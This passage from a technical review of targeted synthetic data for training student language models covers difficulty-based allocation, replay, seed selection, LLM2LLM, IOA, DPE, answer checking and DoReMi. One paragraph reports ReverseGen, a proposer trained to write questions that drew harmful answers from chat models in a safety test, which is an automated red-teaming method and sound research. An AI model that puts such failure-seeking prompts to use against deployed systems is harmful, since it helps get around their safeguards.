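Pass rates are also noisy. Kong and colleagues looked at two problems that the student had solved on all eight of its most recent attempts. Over 32 further attempts, the student solved one every time and the other only 69% of the time. Their method therefore estimates a problem's difficulty from all the student's past attempts at it.

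Using a skill's accuracy as p can overstate the average p(1 − p) of its problems. Suppose the student's accuracy on a skill is 40%. It may have a 40% chance on every problem, in which case p(1 − p) is 0.24 for each. Or it may always solve 40% of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case p(1 − p) is zero for each, and reinforcement learning on them does nothing. The average of p(1 − p) over the problems equals the value for the whole skill minus the variance of the problems' pass rates. The 440 examples that the rule gives this skill in the table could therefore be useful or almost useless, and the developer can find out which by having the student attempt each problem several times.

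A problem with a high value of p(1 − p) may not be worth learning either. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin someone has just flipped landed heads. The model is right half the time, so the question gets the highest possible score, but the model can't learn anything from it.

### When the weakest skill deserves the data

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had each model attempt every problem in GSM8K's training set five times to gauge its difficulty, then trained copies of the model with GRPO on different tenths of the set. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points from the hardest tenth, 34.9 from a random tenth, 24.3 from a tenth of medium difficulty and 8.3 from the easiest tenth.

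The paper's explanation, however, fits the p(1 − p) argument. With the hardest problems, 29.5% of training steps had a mixture of right and wrong attempts, compared with 7.8% for the easiest. These students could already solve many GSM8K problems, so they could sometimes solve the hardest tenth too. Five attempts also can't distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones, since a student with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails all five attempts 33% of the time. With a weaker student, Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage of the hardest tenth over a random tenth shrank to one point. The hardest problems are therefore a good choice for reinforcement learning if the student sometimes solves them.

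If the student never solves the training problems, the developer can use supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the student's own successes. The case for giving the weakest skill more data is therefore stronger with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, although the largest gains in DataEnvGym still came at middle difficulty.

The developer can also make the problems easier. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCALECUA* for models that operate a desktop computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. When the student failed a task, their software found the first step where the student went wrong and split the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting point and automatic check. It also chained tasks the student had solved into harder ones. Adding both kinds to the training pool raised the score on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, from 64.6% to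 68.7%. Lv and colleagues don't report how much of this gain came from the easier tasks.

So far the rules have treated all skills as equally important and as independent of each other. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out what a developer would have to estimate without these assumptions. The value of training on a skill is the sum of three parts:

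- the progress to expect on that skill, multiplied by its importance
- the progress or loss on every other skill, each multiplied by its own importance
- the effect on how much the student can learn later.

Suppose a student model scores 5% on one skill and 40% on another, and 100 examples would raise the weaker skill by 2 points or the stronger one by 6. If both skills matter equally, the developer should give the examples to the stronger skill. If the weaker skill is four times as important, its 2 points count as 8, so it should get the examples instead. It should also get them if it is a prerequisite, such as solving equations, and improving it would raise three other equally important skills by 2 points each, for a total gain of 8 points.

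A pass rate measures none of these three parts directly. Pappalardo and colleagues used a language model to estimate some of them before training. Given descriptions of 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game, the model predicted which goals would help with others and which the learner could already begin to learn. The resulting curriculum gave the largest gains when only one target goal mattered. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for one type of learner and larger for another that could reuse behaviours it had learned. The learners were game-playing agents, so this is only indirect evidence for language models.

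Adding data without targeting weak skills may leave them behind, even if the average score rises. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* compares models' skills before and after training on synthetic data accumulated over several rounds. Strong skills tended to get stronger, while weak ones often improved little or got worse.

### Protecting what the student already knows

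Training on one skill changes weights that the student also uses for others, so its performance on those can fall, which is called *forgetting*. The error rule makes forgetting more likely because it gives the fewest examples to the skills the student performs best, where performance has the furthest to fall. In the example, the skill at 95% gets only 26 of the 1,000. The usual protection is *replay*, which mixes examples of earlier material into the new training data.

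*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a tiny model with two million parameters. The model learned in turn to add three-digit numbers, reverse them, sort them and do modular addition, forgetting earlier tasks as it learned later ones. The forgetting disappeared entirely when examples of the earlier tasks, which the model had generated itself, were mixed into the training data. In larger models, replay doesn't always remove all the forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay alone cut forgetting about threefold on average without reducing what the model learned from the new data. Adding a mild regularisation penalty to replay cut forgetting more than sevenfold.

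The share of replay can be small. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had become fragile from repeated training on the same solutions. After further training on other material, its extra loss was 13.1 points. When the model's own earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss fell to 1.1 points, with an interval that included zero. The researchers tried replay only in the gentler of their later training stages, so a harsher one might need more.

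A uniform floor protects only the skills in the profile. If the developer tested the student on four kinds of mathematics, a floor across those four does not protect the student's ability to translate or summarise. To protect skills outside the profile, the developer needs to replay broader data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replaying general web text during fine-tuning significantly reduced forgetting of that kind of text.

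The floor also lets the developer correct a mistaken diagnosis. If a rule gives a problem no data because its estimated pass rate is zero, the student never attempts it again and the estimate never changes. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) favours problems of intermediate difficulty but periodically retests those it has set aside as solved or unsolvable. In a short run of 250 steps, its program labelled many problems unsolvable and rarely selected problems the student had not yet seen for training.

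*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method, sets the floor by adding a constant. It gives each problem the weight √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05, where p is the student's success rate on that problem. A problem the student always fails has a weight of 0.05, and one it solves half the time has 0.55, so the second comes up 11 times as often but the first still appears. The square root also makes the weights more even. In the example, the skill at 5% would get 169 examples instead of 87.

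Lv and colleagues draw 20% of each batch at random. They draw the rest with weights that follow a bell curve, exp(−(p − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.25²)), where p is the task's pass rate. The weight peaks at a pass rate of 50% and falls to about 61% of its maximum at 25% and 75%. When they removed this sampler, the OSWorld score fell from 68.7% to 63.7%. That comparison tests the bell curve and the random draws together, so it doesn't show how much the random draws contributed. They also discard tasks with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% before training starts, so the random draws don't cover skills the student has mastered.

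A result in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) supports keeping every skill in each round, even when most of the budget goes to a few of them, rather than working through the weaknesses one at a time. The paper compared mixing all difficulty levels throughout training with dividing the same budget into stages, from easy to hard. On both types of logical reasoning it tested, mixing did best, three stages came next and six stages did worst.

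### Choosing which problems to build on

An allocation rule can also work on single problems, without a list of skills. Kessler and colleagues took this approach in the most thorough comparison of selection scores for synthetic data. Each round of their loop had five steps:

1. The student answers every problem in a fixed seed collection.
2. A program gives each problem a score based on the student's answer and selects the top 1,000.
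3. The teacher writes one new problem modelled on each selected seed, then solves it.
4. The new examples join all those from earlier rounds.
5. The researchers discard the previous round's training, train the original student on the whole collection, and test it.

The experiments used four pairs of students and datasets. GPT-4o was the teacher for three of them, and o3-mini wrote the new problems for Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The last column gives the student's accuracy after training on seeds chosen by the method that did best overall.

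| Dataset | Student | Seed problems | Examples after the last round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7,473 | 10,000 | 80.6% |
| Math1-3, the three easiest levels of MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3,504 | 10,000 | 56.1% |
| ProntoQA, true-or-false logic questions | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 2,880 | 8,000 | 96.9% |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2,217 | 6,000 | 85.0% |

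The main comparison covered six ways to choose the 1,000 seeds:

- *Random selection* ignores the student's answers, so it amounts to a static baseline.
- *High loss* takes the problems where the student was least sure of its own answer.
- *Low reward* takes the answers that a separate reward model rated worst.
- *Judging by the teacher* has the teacher answer each problem too, mark both answers from 1 to 10, and sort the problems into hard and easy. Seeds come from the hard ones.
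- *Lion* uses the same marks but takes equal numbers of hard and easy problems.
- *BADGE* looks for problems that would change the student a lot and in different directions from one another.

The loss in the second method is the average of −log(q) over the words and word-pieces in the student's answer, where q is the probability the student gave to each one. The loss is 0.11 if the student gives each one a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. Calculating the loss doesn't require the right answer or a call to the teacher.

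The earlier figure of 33% to 100% more data for random selection compares it with the best method on each dataset. To find the best method overall, Kessler and colleagues compared every pair of methods at each dataset size and counted a win when the gap between their average scores was larger than their two standard errors combined. Selecting examples with high loss did best. Having the teacher judge examples did less well and cost far more, because the teacher had to answer and mark thousands of problems to choose 1,000. Kessler and colleagues conclude that a developer would do better to spend that money on more examples. Lion and BADGE, which both aim for variety, were barely better than random selection.

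Selecting for low reward did well on some datasets but worse than random selection on Game of 24. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and Kessler and colleagues think such puzzles were unlike anything in its training data. The rankings come from three runs per method and test sets of 200 to 500 questions, so they are better evidence for the broad pattern than for the order of methods with similar scores.

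Kessler and colleagues separately tried the simplest version of the error rule, which selects problems the student got wrong. It matched high-loss selection on Math1-3 and Game of 24 and was about as good as the best methods on ProntoQA, but it did much worse than random selection on GSM8K. This may be partly because a right-or-wrong score can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure. High-loss selection also tends to pick problems the student gets wrong, but it skips those where the student is confidently wrong, because their loss is low. Like the p(1 − p) rule, it favours problems where the outcome is uncertain.

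None of these methods had a uniform floor. The loop still had some protection against forgetting, because the student always restarted from its original weights and trained on the data from every round. But each student was trained and tested on a single dataset, so the results don't show whether picking only the top-scoring seeds would damage its other skills.

### Concentrating the budget and aiming it

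Kessler and colleagues also tried drawing seeds at random, giving higher-scoring problems a higher probability, but this did worse on GSM8K than taking the top 1,000. They used a *softmax*, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. If the scores are losses from 0.1 to 0.5, the highest-scoring problem is only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest. Their selection had almost the same distribution of losses as a uniformly random one. A developer can widen the differences in probability by first dividing the scores by their standard deviation, so that a problem two standard deviations above another is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

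Any rule that departs from equal shares concentrates the budget on fewer skills and also selects which skills get more. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, separated these effects in an image task, outlining camouflaged animals. They sorted 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 groups and used a sharpened softmax to direct 1,000 generated training images towards the groups where the model was least certain. In another version, they assigned the same shares in reverse order, so that the groups where the model was most certain got the most images.

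Models trained with the targeted images scored 0.0024 higher than those trained with randomly chosen ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where these models scored about 0.70. Dobhal and Singh had decided to count a difference only if it exceeded twice the variation between training runs, which came to 0.0069. Allocating the budget according to the model's true test errors, which a developer wouldn't normally know, gave a difference of only 0.0008. The reversed version had the highest average in all four comparisons, but every difference was within the noise. The experiment could not have detected a very small benefit from targeting, and groups of similar-looking photographs may not correspond to the kinds of images the model gets wrong.

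The reversed allocation is a useful control for language models too. In the example with four skills, a developer would train one student with the shares 26, 158, 316 and 500 and another with the same shares in reverse. If both improve equally, the diagnosis contributed nothing. Kessler and colleagues made a similar comparison on GSM8K, between the seeds with the highest loss and those with the lowest. Both selections were concentrated, but the high-loss seeds gave better results, so the choice of seeds did matter in that case.

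### How difficulty passes from seeds to new examples

Choosing difficult seeds helps only if the teacher's new problems are also difficult. Kessler and colleagues checked this by scoring the seeds and the new problems with the same measures. The median loss of a set of seeds had a very high rank correlation with the median loss of the problems written from it, so harder sets of seeds led to harder sets of new problems. For single problems the correlation was low, though still distinguishable from zero, so a hard seed could easily lead to an easy problem.

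Both can be true because averaging many problems cancels out most of the variation between them. Suppose the correlation between a seed's difficulty and that of its new problem is 0.2, and the developer picks seeds that are 1.5 standard deviations harder than average. The expected difficulty of each new problem is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 standard deviations above average. A single new problem has only about a 62% chance of being harder than average. But the average difficulty of 1,000 new problems varies by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the set as a whole is almost certain to be harder.

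In this example, the new problems lose most of the seeds' extra difficulty. A high rank correlation doesn't rule that out, because it shows only that the sets stay in the same order. The teacher's instructions also affect difficulty. For GSM8K, Kessler and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each problem a bit harder by adding one to three operations, so some of the difficulty came from the prompt.

The students' accuracy on the new problems mostly agreed with the scores. On GSM8K and Math1-3, students did worse on problems written from high-loss seeds than on those from random seeds. On ProntoQA there was no clear difference, and on Game of 24 the difference had faded by the last round, when the student could solve most of the new puzzles. A developer who wants problems with a pass rate near 50% therefore can't rely on seeds with that pass rate, and has to test the student on the new problems.

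## Producing the new examples and retraining the student

After deciding how many examples each weakness gets, the developer has to find or write them. The easiest source is an existing pool. STAT-Sel, for instance, drew most often on the MATH training problems that needed the student's missing skills. People wrote those problems and their answers, so they are mostly reliable, but the developer needs another source for any skill the pool doesn't cover.

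The developer can pay people to write the examples the pool lacks, or prompt a teacher model to write them. *CRAFT* allows either and used a teacher in its experiments. The prompt contained some examples of the weak skill and descriptions of that skill, the broader skill above it in the tree, and the related skills beside it. The developer can also train a separate model to find questions that the student fails.

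### Writing new problems from failed ones

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, built an early loop for developers who have only a few dozen or a few hundred examples. The student was Llama-2-7B and the teacher was GPT-3.5, both weak by today's standards. Each round had four steps:

1. The student trains on the seed examples and any new ones from earlier rounds.
2. It answers the seed examples again, and a program collects the ones it still gets wrong.
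3. For each of these, the teacher writes one new example that tests the same idea with different content.
4. The new examples join the training set, and the next round starts again from the original student.

This needs no separate diagnostic set, but the loop stops producing new examples once the student has memorised the seeds. With 90 seed examples from one dataset, ten rounds produced only 22 new ones.

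The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were largest when data were scarce. With 74 problems from GSM8K, fine-tuning alone gave 0.99% accuracy, and adding 391 new problems raised this to 19.56%. With the full training set of 7,473 problems, accuracy rose from 36.01% to 41.24%. On CaseHOLD, a test of matching legal arguments to court rulings, the gain was 33 points with 225 seed examples but 0.2 points with 45,000.

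Some of the gain from small seed sets probably came from longer training. Lee and colleagues made three passes through the data in batches of 128, so 74 examples gave the student about three weight updates, while 465 gave it about twelve. Comparisons between training sets of similar size are therefore more informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent after adding three kinds of data to the same seeds. The untargeted examples come from AugGPT, in which the teacher writes variations on every seed, whether or not the student fails it, so AugGPT is close to a static baseline.

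| Task | Seeds only | More real examples | Untargeted teacher examples | LLM2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.59 | 19.86 | 18.12 | 23.73 |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 28.78 | 37.11 | 63.42 | 64.50 |
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 60.14 | 89.00 | 89.86 | 92.14 |
| TREC (types of question) | 26.20 | 89.20 | 32.80 | 78.80 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 52.87 | 72.94 | 88.07 | 92.66 |

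Targeted examples beat untargeted ones on all five tasks, but the lead was often small. The 46-point lead on TREC is hard to interpret because training on so few examples was very unstable. Increasing the number of TREC seed examples from 60 to 90 raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning from 26.2% to 80.8%. Real examples were better than LLM2LLM's on TREC and worse on the other tasks, so paying people for more data isn't always better, even when their answers are more reliable.

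A better teacher helped, though GPT-4 Turbo helped only slightly more than GPT-3.5. With the 74 GSM8K seeds, the student reached 11.83% when Llama-2-70B wrote the new problems, 19.56% with GPT-3.5 and 19.79% with GPT-4 Turbo. Producing the problems over several rounds also helped. With 100 seeds, the student reached 23.73% after ten rounds that produced 471 problems in total, compared with 16.30% after a single round of 490.

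### Training a model to find failures

LLM2LLM can find only the weaknesses that its seed examples test. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReverseGen, which searches more widely by training a second model, the *proposer*, to write questions that the student gets wrong. The proposer first learns from sample questions what kind to write. It then writes a large batch, filters remove duplicates and invalid questions, and the student answers the rest.

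The program pairs questions the student failed with questions it solved. Training on these pairs makes the proposer more likely to write questions the student fails and less likely to write ones it solves. After several rounds, the student trains on the proposer's questions, usually with answers from GPT-4o mini.

The proposer got much better at finding failures in a safety test, where the share of its questions that drew a harmful answer from Vicuna, an open chat model, rose from 5% to 88% in three rounds. But training a student on questions it fails doesn't necessarily improve it more. In mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 79.89% on GSM8K before training, 80.93% after training on questions from the failure-seeking proposer, and 81.44% after training on questions from one not trained to find failures. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the same test, the student trained on the failure-seeking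 proposer's questions scored 0.3 points higher than the other. Both differences are too small to show whether failure-seeking helped.

The results were clearer for calibration, where the student learned to say "I am unsure" when it was likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues measured how consistently the student was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With 10,000 examples, the score was 0.763 with failure-seeking and 0.729 without. With 2,448 examples, failure-seeking scored 0.703, about the same as an equal number of human-written examples (0.701), but its student answered fewer questions correctly (44.9% against 48.2%).

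The student can also write questions about its own weak skills and have a stronger model answer them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes one such system, KITE. Training with KITE raised Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data.

### Lesson plans and teams of agents

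A weak skill may depend on another skill that the student also lacks, in which case the order of the examples matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, borrow an answer from education. Their framework, IOA, has three parts:

- The *Identifier* has the teacher divide a subject into 25 to 35 modules, then tests both models on each. The gap is the teacher's score minus the student's, divided by the teacher's. If the teacher scores 80% and the student 50%, the gap is 0.375, and anything above 0.3 counts as weak. IOA concentrates on the worst 20–30% of the weak modules, giving extra weight to those that other modules depend on.
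- The *Organizer* puts prerequisites first. The student moves on only when it reaches 90% of the teacher's score on every module in the current stage, which would be 72% in this example. Until then, the teacher writes simpler remedial examples. Between 86% and 92% of modules needed none.
- The *Adapter* tells the teacher how to write for a small model: start with a concrete analogy, divide the reasoning into short steps, use easy numbers and keep to a fixed format.

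The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-3B with OpenAI's o1 as the teacher. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems. MADA was the strongest competing method.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 37.24 | 5.79 | 22.46 |
| MADA | 52.04 | 13.15 | 33.39 |
| Full IOA | 55.79 | 15.53 | 40.64 |
| IOA without the Identifier | 54.23 | 14.92 | 39.87 |
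| IOA without the Organizer | 51.68 | 13.77 | 40.21 |
| IOA without the Adapter | 54.72 | 15.01 | 36.48 |

Without the Identifier, IOA treats all modules alike, which lowered its scores by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Diagnosis therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. Ordering mattered most in mathematics, and rewriting mattered most in programming.

These numbers may be unreliable for two reasons. The original student scores 5.79% on MATH here, but the same model scores 55.8% in the STAT experiments. If it lost some of those points by answering in the wrong format, almost any training data would have raised its score. Also, eight of the paper's nine scores for a student with 7 billion parameters match, to two decimal places, its scores for a student with 14 billion parameters and a different teacher.

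The choice of seed examples had a larger effect than any part of the framework. Replacing IOA's 3,000 seeds with 3,000 from a high-quality public collection raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 6.29% to 27.52%. Tripling the number of seeds instead raised it only to 11.83%.

A teacher that writes only text would soon run out of pictures to ask questions about. In *From Blind Spots to Gains*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this with Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution (DPE). In each round, a diagnosing model grades the student's answers to 200 questions in 12 categories, such as charts and medical images. The diagnosing model then sets each category's share of the new data and describes the student's typical errors, such as ignoring the units on a chart.

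Four software agents then build the examples. One plans each example, one searches the web for a suitable image and edits it if necessary, one writes the question and answer, and one checks the result. The student trains by reinforcement learning on the moderately difficult examples, and the updated student is diagnosed in the next round.

After three rounds of DPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had gained about two points on average across 11 benchmarks. VisPlay, which writes new questions about a fixed set of images without diagnosing the student, produced a one-point gain. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, the student improved from 36.8% to 40.9% with DPE but finished at 36.7% when the diagnosis was removed. On MathVision, diagnosis made a difference of only half a point.

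DPE's diagnosis is also fairly noisy, since its 200 questions are spread over 12 categories, an average of about 17 per category. Jia and colleagues also compared DPE, which used about 3,000 training examples, with training on a static set of 47,000. DPE scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on four benchmarks. However, much stronger models wrote DPE's examples, so the lead could be due to the quality of the examples as well as the targeting.

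### Checking questions and answers

Teacher models make mistakes, and a student trained on a wrong answer learns the mistake. One sign of this is that the student fits its new training data well but doesn't improve on questions whose answers people have checked. Reading a random sample of the new examples finds these errors more directly.

A common safeguard is to keep a problem only when enough of the teacher's solutions agree, as in STAT-Syn's two-out-of-three rule. If the teacher is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over five wrong answers, this rule keeps about 92% of the problems, and about 2.5% of those have a wrong answer, down from 20%. But if the teacher gets a fifth of the problems wrong in the same way every time, its solutions all agree and the rule removes nothing. A second teacher from a different developer is more likely to expose such errors, though two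 models can make the same mistake.

A program can check some answers without relying on any model, by running code against tests or substituting a solution back into an equation. One of IOA's examples describes two friends with seven apples between them, one of whom has one more than the other. Substituting 4 and 3 into x + y = 7 and x − y = 1 confirms the algebra. But the check wouldn't reveal a mistake in turning the story into equations, because the teacher also wrote the equations.

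The safest problems are constructed in a way that guarantees a correct answer. For Game of 24, Kessler and colleagues started from solved puzzles. Given 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, they replaced two of the numbers with unknowns to get a × b − 10 × 8 = 24, then solved for new values. The numbers 26 and 4 also work, so 26, 4, 10 and 8 make a new puzzle with a known solution.

Unsolvable questions are a particular risk when a system looks for failures, because the student fails those too. One of ReverseGen's multiple-choice questions gives two cubic polynomials, f and g, and asks for f(g(x)). The result has degree nine, but all four polynomials listed as answers are cubic. The question still had a right answer because Li and colleagues had added "none" as a fifth option to deal with invalid questions. Without that option, the system would have counted the student's failure on this question as a weakness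 in algebra.

The student never solves such items, and the teacher's attempts at them give different answers. LearnWeak, another system, excludes many of them by keeping only tasks that the teacher solves and the student fails. DPE's checking agent rejects an item if the question lacks necessary information or nobody could verify the answer, and the other agents then write a replacement.

Three language models rated samples of DPE's questions between 4.86 and 4.98 out of 5 for solvability, while the rating for VisPlay's questions fell to 2.98 by the third round. All three were among the four models that helped build DPE's questions, so their ratings may be biased in DPE's favor.

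KITE instead samples several of the student's answers to each question and measures how much they differ in meaning, giving less weight to answers to which the student assigns low probability. It then keeps questions with moderate disagreement, because very little suggests that a question is easy and a great deal suggests that it is far too hard for the student. Like high-loss selection, it skips questions on which the student is confidently wrong, some of which reveal real weaknesses.

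### Repetition and leaked test items

A teacher that sees the same few seeds in every round tends to write the same few problems. The signs are new examples that resemble earlier ones and scores that stop rising after a round or two. In DPE's experiments without image search and editing, for instance, the CharXiv score stopped rising at 38.1%.

ReverseGen's proposer had a similar problem with one well-defended student, Llama-2-7b-chat. Over three rounds, the share of questions that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, but a score for how much the questions differed from the proposer's training data fell from 35.4 to 2.4. A developer who compared the new questions only with one another would have missed this drop, because they didn't become more alike.

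Writing new problems from earlier synthetic ones works worse than writing them only from the original seeds. The examples drift from the original task, any errors in them spread, and the training set grows quickly. If the student fails half of 100 seeds in each of ten rounds, writing one new problem for each failed seed gives 600 examples, including the seeds. If every synthetic problem can also be a seed and the student fails half of those too, the total is nearly 5,800. When Lee and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, training on 4,302 synthetic problems gave 18.3% accuracy, while training on 471 problems written only from the original seeds gave 23.8%.

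Developers can remove near-duplicates, add fresh source material, or make the writing model less predictable. KITE takes the last approach, multiplying the probability of each possible next word by its rank raised to a power α. If the most likely word has probability 0.6 and the third most likely has 0.1, setting α to 1 changes their weights to 0.6 and 0.3, so the first word goes from six times as likely as the third to twice as likely. This produces more unusual questions, and presumably more nonsense, so the checks on answers matter more.

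Test questions can also leak into the training data. The developer may have included them among the seeds, or the teacher may reproduce them from its own training data. A rise on one test without a similar rise on other tests of the same skill is a warning sign.

Lee and colleagues checked for leaks by comparing the words in each synthetic example with those in the test items. They ignored common words and divided the number of shared words by the length of the longer text. On GSM8K, the highest overlap was 47%. On SNIPS and TREC, about 7–8% of examples had an overlap above 66%, which they attributed to the texts being very short. This method finds copies but can miss a test problem that the teacher has paraphrased. He, Chen and colleagues therefore also filtered the seed examples for IOA, removing those close in meaning to test items. A developer should run the same check on the generated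 examples, because the teacher can reproduce a test question even when the seeds are clean.

### Restarting, continuing and stopping

Before retraining the student, the developer usually adds the new examples to those from every earlier round. This protects earlier gains, just as a uniform floor protects strong skills within a round. Retraining can start from either the student's latest weights or its original ones.

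Kessler and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and KITE all restart training from the base model each round. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes restarting in its definition of a targeted generator, which takes a dataset and the student trained on it and must return a new dataset that produces a better student from the same base model. Restarting makes rounds easier to compare, because any difference between two students comes from their data and the randomness of training, not from updates in earlier rounds.

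The main direct comparison between restarting the student and continuing to train it is in *LLM2LLM*. Restarting gave 23.75% on GSM8K and 64.5% on CaseHOLD, while continuing gave 14.71% and 60.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the continued student overfitted the few seeds it kept seeing. It also made fewer errors on those seeds, so the teacher wrote only 230 new GSM8K problems for it, compared with 471 for the restarted student. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of restarting with that of having about twice as much new data.

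Restarting takes more computing time as the data accumulate. In a loop that adds 1,000 examples in each of ten rounds, a student that continues on only the new examples processes 10,000 in total, while one that restarts each round on all the examples so far processes 55,000. In Lee and colleagues' experiments starting from 747 GSM8K problems, the main burden was training and testing the student, which took 14.5 hours on four graphics processors. The teacher's work cost $3.64.

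DPE and IOA continue training from the student's latest weights. This suits reinforcement learning, where restarting would discard abilities the student needs for the next set of problems. The usual worry is that the student will forget earlier skills. He, Chen and colleagues tracked some of the modules that IOA's student had already mastered and found no systematic decline, which they attribute to later modules reusing earlier skills. A student whose weaknesses are unrelated wouldn't get that practice with earlier skills.

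The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, such as DPE's three. IOA stops work on a module once the student reaches 90% of the teacher's score. Requiring 100% could keep the loop running forever, since the student may never match the teacher. Lee and colleagues instead ran many rounds and kept the best student. They had no separate validation set for GSM8K and TREC, so they picked the best round by its score on the test set.

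Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the result look too good. Suppose ten rounds produce students with the same true accuracy of 20%, and each takes a 1,000-question test. If the errors in their scores are independent, the best score will be about two points too high on average. The students in a real loop answer the same questions, which reduces this bias. The bias is too small to explain the seven-point advantage of ten rounds over one, but it could account for some of the narrower leads in the table. A developer can avoid it by using validation questions to choose the round and using the held-out test only once, at the end.

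The best round to stop at can also depend on the skill. With DPE, the average score of the stronger student, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose mostly in the first round and slightly in each of the next two. But the student's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 76.2% to 78.0% by the second round, then fell back to 76.2% in the third.

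## Adjusting the data within a single training run

A student's weaknesses change as it trains, so a profile measured at the start of a round can be out of date before the round ends. Software can measure the student during training and adjust the data it trains on next. These measurements have to take little compute, so in pretraining the software usually relies on the loss for each kind of text. In reinforcement learning, it can use pass rates, which take no extra compute because the student attempts the problems anyway.

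### Reweighting domains by excess loss

Pretraining text comes from several *domains*, such as code, web pages and scientific papers. A domain's *weight* is the probability of drawing the next text from it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls a mix static if the weights stay fixed throughout training and dynamic if they change in stages.

The simplest dynamic rule would favour the domains with the highest loss. But *DomainPilot* (2026) points out that a high loss may come from noise in the text rather than anything the student could learn. For example, training won't help a model predict a list of random passwords. *Excess loss* corrects for this by subtracting a reference model's loss on the same text from the student's. If the reference model's loss is much lower, the student probably has room to improve.

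Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose a pretraining mix in three steps:

1. A small reference model trains on an initial mix.
2. A second small model, the proxy, trains while a program adjusts the domain weights according to the proxy's excess loss.
3. The program averages the weights over the proxy's whole run, and the full-size model trains on that fixed mix.

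At each step of the proxy's training, the program multiplies every domain's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Negative excess losses count as zero. The program also spreads 0.1% of the total weight evenly across the domains as a floor. The table shows one update with invented losses, without the floor.

| Domain | Proxy's loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Weight before | Weight after |
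|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 33% | 29% |
| Web text | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 44% |
| Chat logs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 33% | 27% |

The chat logs have the highest loss, but their weight falls because the reference model does no better on them. The updates compound, so if the gaps stayed the same for ten updates, web text would have 98% of the weight. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) tries to reduce these swings by estimating a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of values.

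Xie, Pham and colleagues ran DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 domains, using a reference model and a proxy model with 280 million parameters each. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mix scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tasks than one trained on the Pile's default mix, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its loss was lower than the other model's even in the domains whose share had shrunk. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

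DoReMi never measures the large model, so it can't respond to that model's own weaknesses. Its weights also depend on the choice of proxy. With a proxy of a billion parameters, a different collection of web text gained the most weight.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) moved the adjustment into the main run in *Sheared LLaMA*. They cut parts out of LLaMA2-7B to make models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then continued pretraining them on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The cuts had damaged some kinds of knowledge more than others. With the original mix, the smaller model's loss on code from GitHub fell below the reference loss, while its loss on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed well above it.

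The method, *dynamic batch loading*, regularly measures the student's loss on held-out text from each domain and updates the domain proportions in nearly the same way as DoReMi. It uses a formula fitted to the LLaMA2 models to predict the loss that a model of the student's size would have reached if trained from scratch, so it doesn't need to train a reference model. Over the run, C4 supplied 49.2% of the data, compared with 15.0% in the original mix. The gaps between the student's loss and the predicted loss became similar across domains, and the student did better on other tasks than with the original mix.

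### Whether reweighting beats equal shares

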